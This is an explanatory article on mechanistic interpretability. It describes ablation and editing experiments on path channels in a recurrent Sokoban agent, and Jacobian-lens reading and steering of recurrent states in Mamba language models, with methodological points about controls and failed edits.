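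### Sorting the channels of a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) uses both interventions and the network's weights to explain how a recurrent network solves these puzzles.

The network has 1.29 million parameters. Its input is a 10 × 10 board with four boxes, and its core is three ConvLSTM layers. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose hidden state is a stack of grids and whose weights are small filters, called kernels. The kernels cover 3 × 3 squares, so each square's new value depends on that square and its eight neighbours. All three layers run three times before each move, and a small final network then outputs the move.

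Each layer has 32 channels of 100 neurons, one per square, which makes 96 channels in total. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel and sorted them by hand:

| Group | What a high value marks | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Movements in two or more directions | 29 |
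| Grid next action | The next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | The next move, on every square | 4 |
| Entity | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Nothing recognisable | 21 |

The 59 channels in the first three groups are the path channels. Many channels are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, so the researchers had to correct the offsets before comparing activity with positions.

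To check the labels, the researchers predicted each channel's activity from the current board and the future movements. The correlation between predicted and real activity was 66% for box-movement channels, 51% for agent-movement channels, 48% for combined channels and 40% for channels without a label. The evidence for the combined group, which is the largest, is therefore not much stronger than for the unlabeled channels. The researchers also report that predictions from the current board alone gave correlations below 20% for every channel. This is odd for the channels that mark targets, since the input to those predictions included the targets' positions.

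The network relies surprisingly little on its cell state. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of every move lowered performance by 21%, but doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level. Most of its memory therefore passes through the hidden state.

### Erasing one step of memory

If the path channels hold a plan, they should depend on their memory more than the other channels do. To test this, the researchers set a channel's previous value to zero and recomputed its activity. The channel could still receive information from the observation and from unedited channels, but it lost the information it had stored.

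In the two-neuron network, neuron 1 is normally at 1.9 after A,A. Erasing its stored value just before the second A leaves it at 1.0, whereas ordinary ablation sets it to 0. The difference matters for the next-action channels, because the agent can't move without them. Ablating them would presumably ruin its play, even though they store little from one move to the next.

These are the results on levels of medium difficulty:

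| Channels that lost their memory | Number | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% ± 2.8 |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% ± 1.9 |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% ± 2.4 |

The groups differ in size, so 57.6% and 10.5% aren't directly comparable. When 37 channels from each group are compared, the path channels still matter about four times as much. The 10.5% isn't negligible, though, so some of the other channels must also store something useful. The test also can't show that the path channels specifically store a plan, since losing any information that the agent needs for several moves would have a similar effect.

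### Making the agent take a different move

A better test of the labels is to write a different move into the channels and see whether the agent makes it. Taufeeque and colleagues tried this at 10,000 steps of play, counting a step as a success if they could produce any of the alternative moves they aimed for:

| Edited channels or probe | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next action | 99.7% |
| Grid next action | 98.9% |
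| Box and agent movement | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The next-action channels score highest, but their scores are the least informative about planning because these channels come just before the final choice of move. The box-movement channels are further from the output, so their score of 86.3% is stronger evidence of planning.

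The researchers explain the 53.2% by saying that agent-movement channels affect the move only when the agent isn't pushing a box. They didn't exclude steps with pushes, so the score includes steps where the edit shouldn't work. The explanation is plausible, and scoring steps with and without pushes separately would test it.

The two probe scores come from the 2024 study of the same network. There, Taufeeque and colleagues used the smallest edit that would raise a probe's output to a chosen level $\alpha$:

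$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\; \alpha - p^\top h)$$

where $p$ holds the probe's weights. With $p = (3, 4)$, $h = (1, 0.5)$ and $\alpha = 30$, the output starts at 5. The edit adds (3, 4) to the state, which raises the output by 25 to exactly 30. They also set the outputs for the other directions to zero.

Averaged over all attempted directions, the edits worked 49.3% of the time for boxes and 7.1% for the agent. The 82.5% and 20.7% are best-case scores, which count a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. Edits to boxes tended to fail when the new move would have trapped the box.

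Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes found a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The gap between 53.2% and 20.7% for the agent's movements supports this. For boxes, however, the ranges overlap (86.3% ± 2.1 and 82.5% ± 2.5), and the earlier study used harder levels. The main advantage of the channels is that they are simpler to read and connect directly to the weights.

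### Random edits that also work

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a separately trained network of the same design. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then added a probe's vector for "never" at the squares on the short route, and the probe's vector for a direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

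Each result below is an average over five probes. The random vectors had similar lengths to the trained ones:

| Edited layer | Agent's route: trained | Agent's route: random | Box's route: trained | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often had a success rate of about 30%, perhaps because disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent along the other one. Without this control, the 56.2% for boxes in layer 1 would look much more convincing than it is. Results also varied widely between random probes, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The 200 levels of each type were reflections and rotations of only 25 designs, so they were less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

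### How a plan grows and how the network prunes it

The edits show that the path channels affect the agent's moves, but not how a plan gets into them. To explain that, Taufeeque and colleagues followed the channels' activity from tick to tick (a tick is one pass through the three layers) and read the kernels that connect them:

1. The encoder activates box-movement channels on a few squares near the boxes and targets.
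2. Kernels within a channel extend this activity in a straight line. In a box-right channel, one kernel passes it to the right, forwards from a box, and another passes it to the left, backwards from a target.
3. Weaker kernels between channels for different directions let a path turn. Because they are weaker, paths continue straight where they can.
4. Walls and targets add negative values, which stop a path from growing through them.
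5. Channels for different directions inhibit one another on the same square, so the most active direction suppresses the rest.

The same kernels extend and prune paths. A kernel multiplies its input, so it passes on both positive and negative values. When a path runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the path and erases it.

On one 20 × 20 level, a path growing backwards from the target reached a junction, continued straight up, turned right and hit a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back towards the junction, where a different branch then became active and connected with the path from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the planned path ran straight through it.

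They repeated this across 512 levels, using cases where a path's activity fell by more than half in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. In short-term channels, negative values also come from competition between directions, and the researchers had not filtered out those cases.

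Long-term channels store moves more than about ten steps ahead, which helps when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. If the first box will go right and the second down, the short-term channel for "right" keeps the input gate of the short-term channel for "down" closed. After the first box moves, the inhibition stops, and the long-term channel for "down" can pass on its stored move. A plot would show activity moving from one channel to another, and the weights explain why it moves then.

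Several further edits tested predictions of this account:

- On a level with two equally good routes, one direction normally wins within two steps. Ablating the kernels between the two directions left both routes active. Using probes in 2024, the group had found no mechanism for choosing between plans.
- The account implies that the network takes whichever route connects first, not necessarily the shortest. The researchers started it with two partly drawn routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares from completion, and it chose the longer one. With three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one.
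- On large boards, the activity fades before a path is complete. Multiplying the recurrent kernels by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels of up to 25 × 25, where it had previously failed above 15 × 15.

The researchers also examined four more networks trained from different random starting points, labelling each channel automatically by how well it predicts future moves. On the original network, this method recovered the hand-labelled box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%. All four networks had short-term and long-term channels and similar extension kernels, and most had the same inhibition between directions. The replication didn't include the memory ablation or the edits to the agent's moves, so the causal evidence still comes mainly from one network.

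Some behaviour remains unexplained. The agent sometimes switches from one box to another and back to save steps, and moving it by one square at the start can change its plan for no apparent reason.

### Readable but unneeded content in Mamba

In the Sokoban network, the results of reading a plan mostly agreed with the results of changing it. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) found a larger gap between the two in language models. They studied three generations of Mamba with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, the transformer Pythia, and Nemotron-3.5, which combines Mamba and attention layers.

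A Mamba model has two places to look for information. The residual stream is a list of numbers for each token that passes from layer to layer, while the recurrent state passes from token to token within a layer. To read the recurrent state, the researchers used a Jacobian lens. They averaged, over 1,000 passages of text, how a small change in a layer's state affects the model's final activations:

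$$\bar{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_t}\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state and $Z$ is the sum of the final layer's activations over the passage. Multiplying a state by $\bar{J}$ and applying the model's usual output layer gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. Unlike a probe, this lens doesn't need labelled examples.

One test used the prompt "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border ...". The word "Seattle" never appears in the prompt, but the state lens ranked it first in one layer of Mamba-2 from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 in every layer partway through the prompt.

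In all six kinds of task with a known intermediate concept, the lens could read Mamba-2's state better than its residual stream. On a scale from 0 to 1, the state scored 0.557 and the residual stream 0.475 for questions that need two steps of reasoning. For correcting typing errors, the scores were 0.706 and 0.303. Shuffling the state's coordinates lowered its scores to 0.021 and 0.040, so the lens was reading real information from the state.

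The researchers then removed up to ten of the lens directions most active in Mamba-2's state, at each token in the middle half of the layers. All 37 of the model's previously correct answers stayed correct. The same ablation in the residual stream left 22 correct, but so did a control that removed ordinary coordinates with a similar share of the variation. A second control left 26 correct. Neither ablation therefore gave clear evidence that the model needed the particular directions found by the lens.

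They also tried to replace one concept with another. If $a$ and $b$ are the lens directions for the old and new concepts, each of length 1, an exchange swaps the amounts of $a$ and $b$ in the state. This can backfire, because a state that already contains more of $b$ than of $a$ ends up with less of it. Their steering method avoids the problem:

$$s' = s + |s^\top a|\,(b - a)$$

Without the absolute value, a state with $s^\top a = -0.5$ would move away from the new concept instead of towards it.

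One task was simply to name the new concept, for example to answer "Brazil" instead of "Canada" when asked for a country. An edit succeeded if the new word entered the model's top five predictions. The other task was to use the concept to answer a two-step question. These are the results of editing only the recurrent state:

| Model | Naming: exchange | Naming: steering | Two-step: no edit | Two-step: exchange | Two-step: steering |
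|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 31/446 | 290/446 | 1/90 | 1/90 | 1/90 |
| Mamba-2 | 1/335 | 258/335 | 1/90 | 1/90 | 2/90 |
| Mamba-3 | 7/728 | 662/728 | 1/90 | 1/90 | 16/90 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 0/621 | 489/621 | 0/90 | 0/90 | 5/90 |

Steering clearly affects which word the models output. Steering in random directions with edits of the same size never worked in Mamba-1 or Mamba-2, and succeeded at most 10 times in Mamba-3 and 17 times in Nemotron. The researchers didn't match the steering edits and the exchanges in size, so the table doesn't show that steering achieves more for a given amount of change.

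On the two-step questions, only Mamba-3 improved substantially. In one question, the researchers replaced "elephant" with "snake", which changed the required answer to "tongue". Steering the state alone produced "tongue", but steering both the state and the residual stream produced "snake". Steering both never produced the required answer on any of the 90 questions, and on 74 of them the model just output the new concept. It is evidently much easier to make the model output a concept than to make it reason with that concept.

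### When an edit fails

Mamba-2's 37 unchanged answers rule out a large effect of that ablation on those questions, but they don't show that the model ignores its recurrent state. With so few questions, the 95% interval for the share that stay correct runs from 90.6% to 100%, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The residual stream, or the rest of the state, may also have carried the same information. Steering the same model's state brought the new word into its top five predictions in 258 of the 335 naming trials and made it the top prediction in 203, so the state can influence the output.

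An edit can also fail because the network can't do what the test requires. Without any edit, Mamba-2 answered only 25 of the 90 two-step questions correctly. If it can't answer the question for "snake", even successfully replacing "elephant" with "snake" won't produce the correct answer. It would be better to use only pairs of concepts for which the unedited model answers both questions correctly.

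If an edit only partly succeeds, the explanation may hold only in some situations, as with the agent-movement channels in Sokoban. The edit may also have been incomplete. In the 2024 study, the researchers changed the plan only at the current square of a box or the agent, while the rest of the hidden state still held the old plan. The agent often returned to a better plan once the editing stopped.

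Researchers can easily find such explanations for a failed edit afterwards, and could use them to excuse almost any result. They should therefore decide beforehand when the edit ought to work, and score those cases separately. A positive control also helps, by showing that the test can detect an effect. In the Sokoban network, for example, editing the pooled next-action channels changed the move 99.7% of the time. If an edit to another group then failed where the explanation being tested predicts success, and no other group held the same information, that would be good evidence against the explanation.
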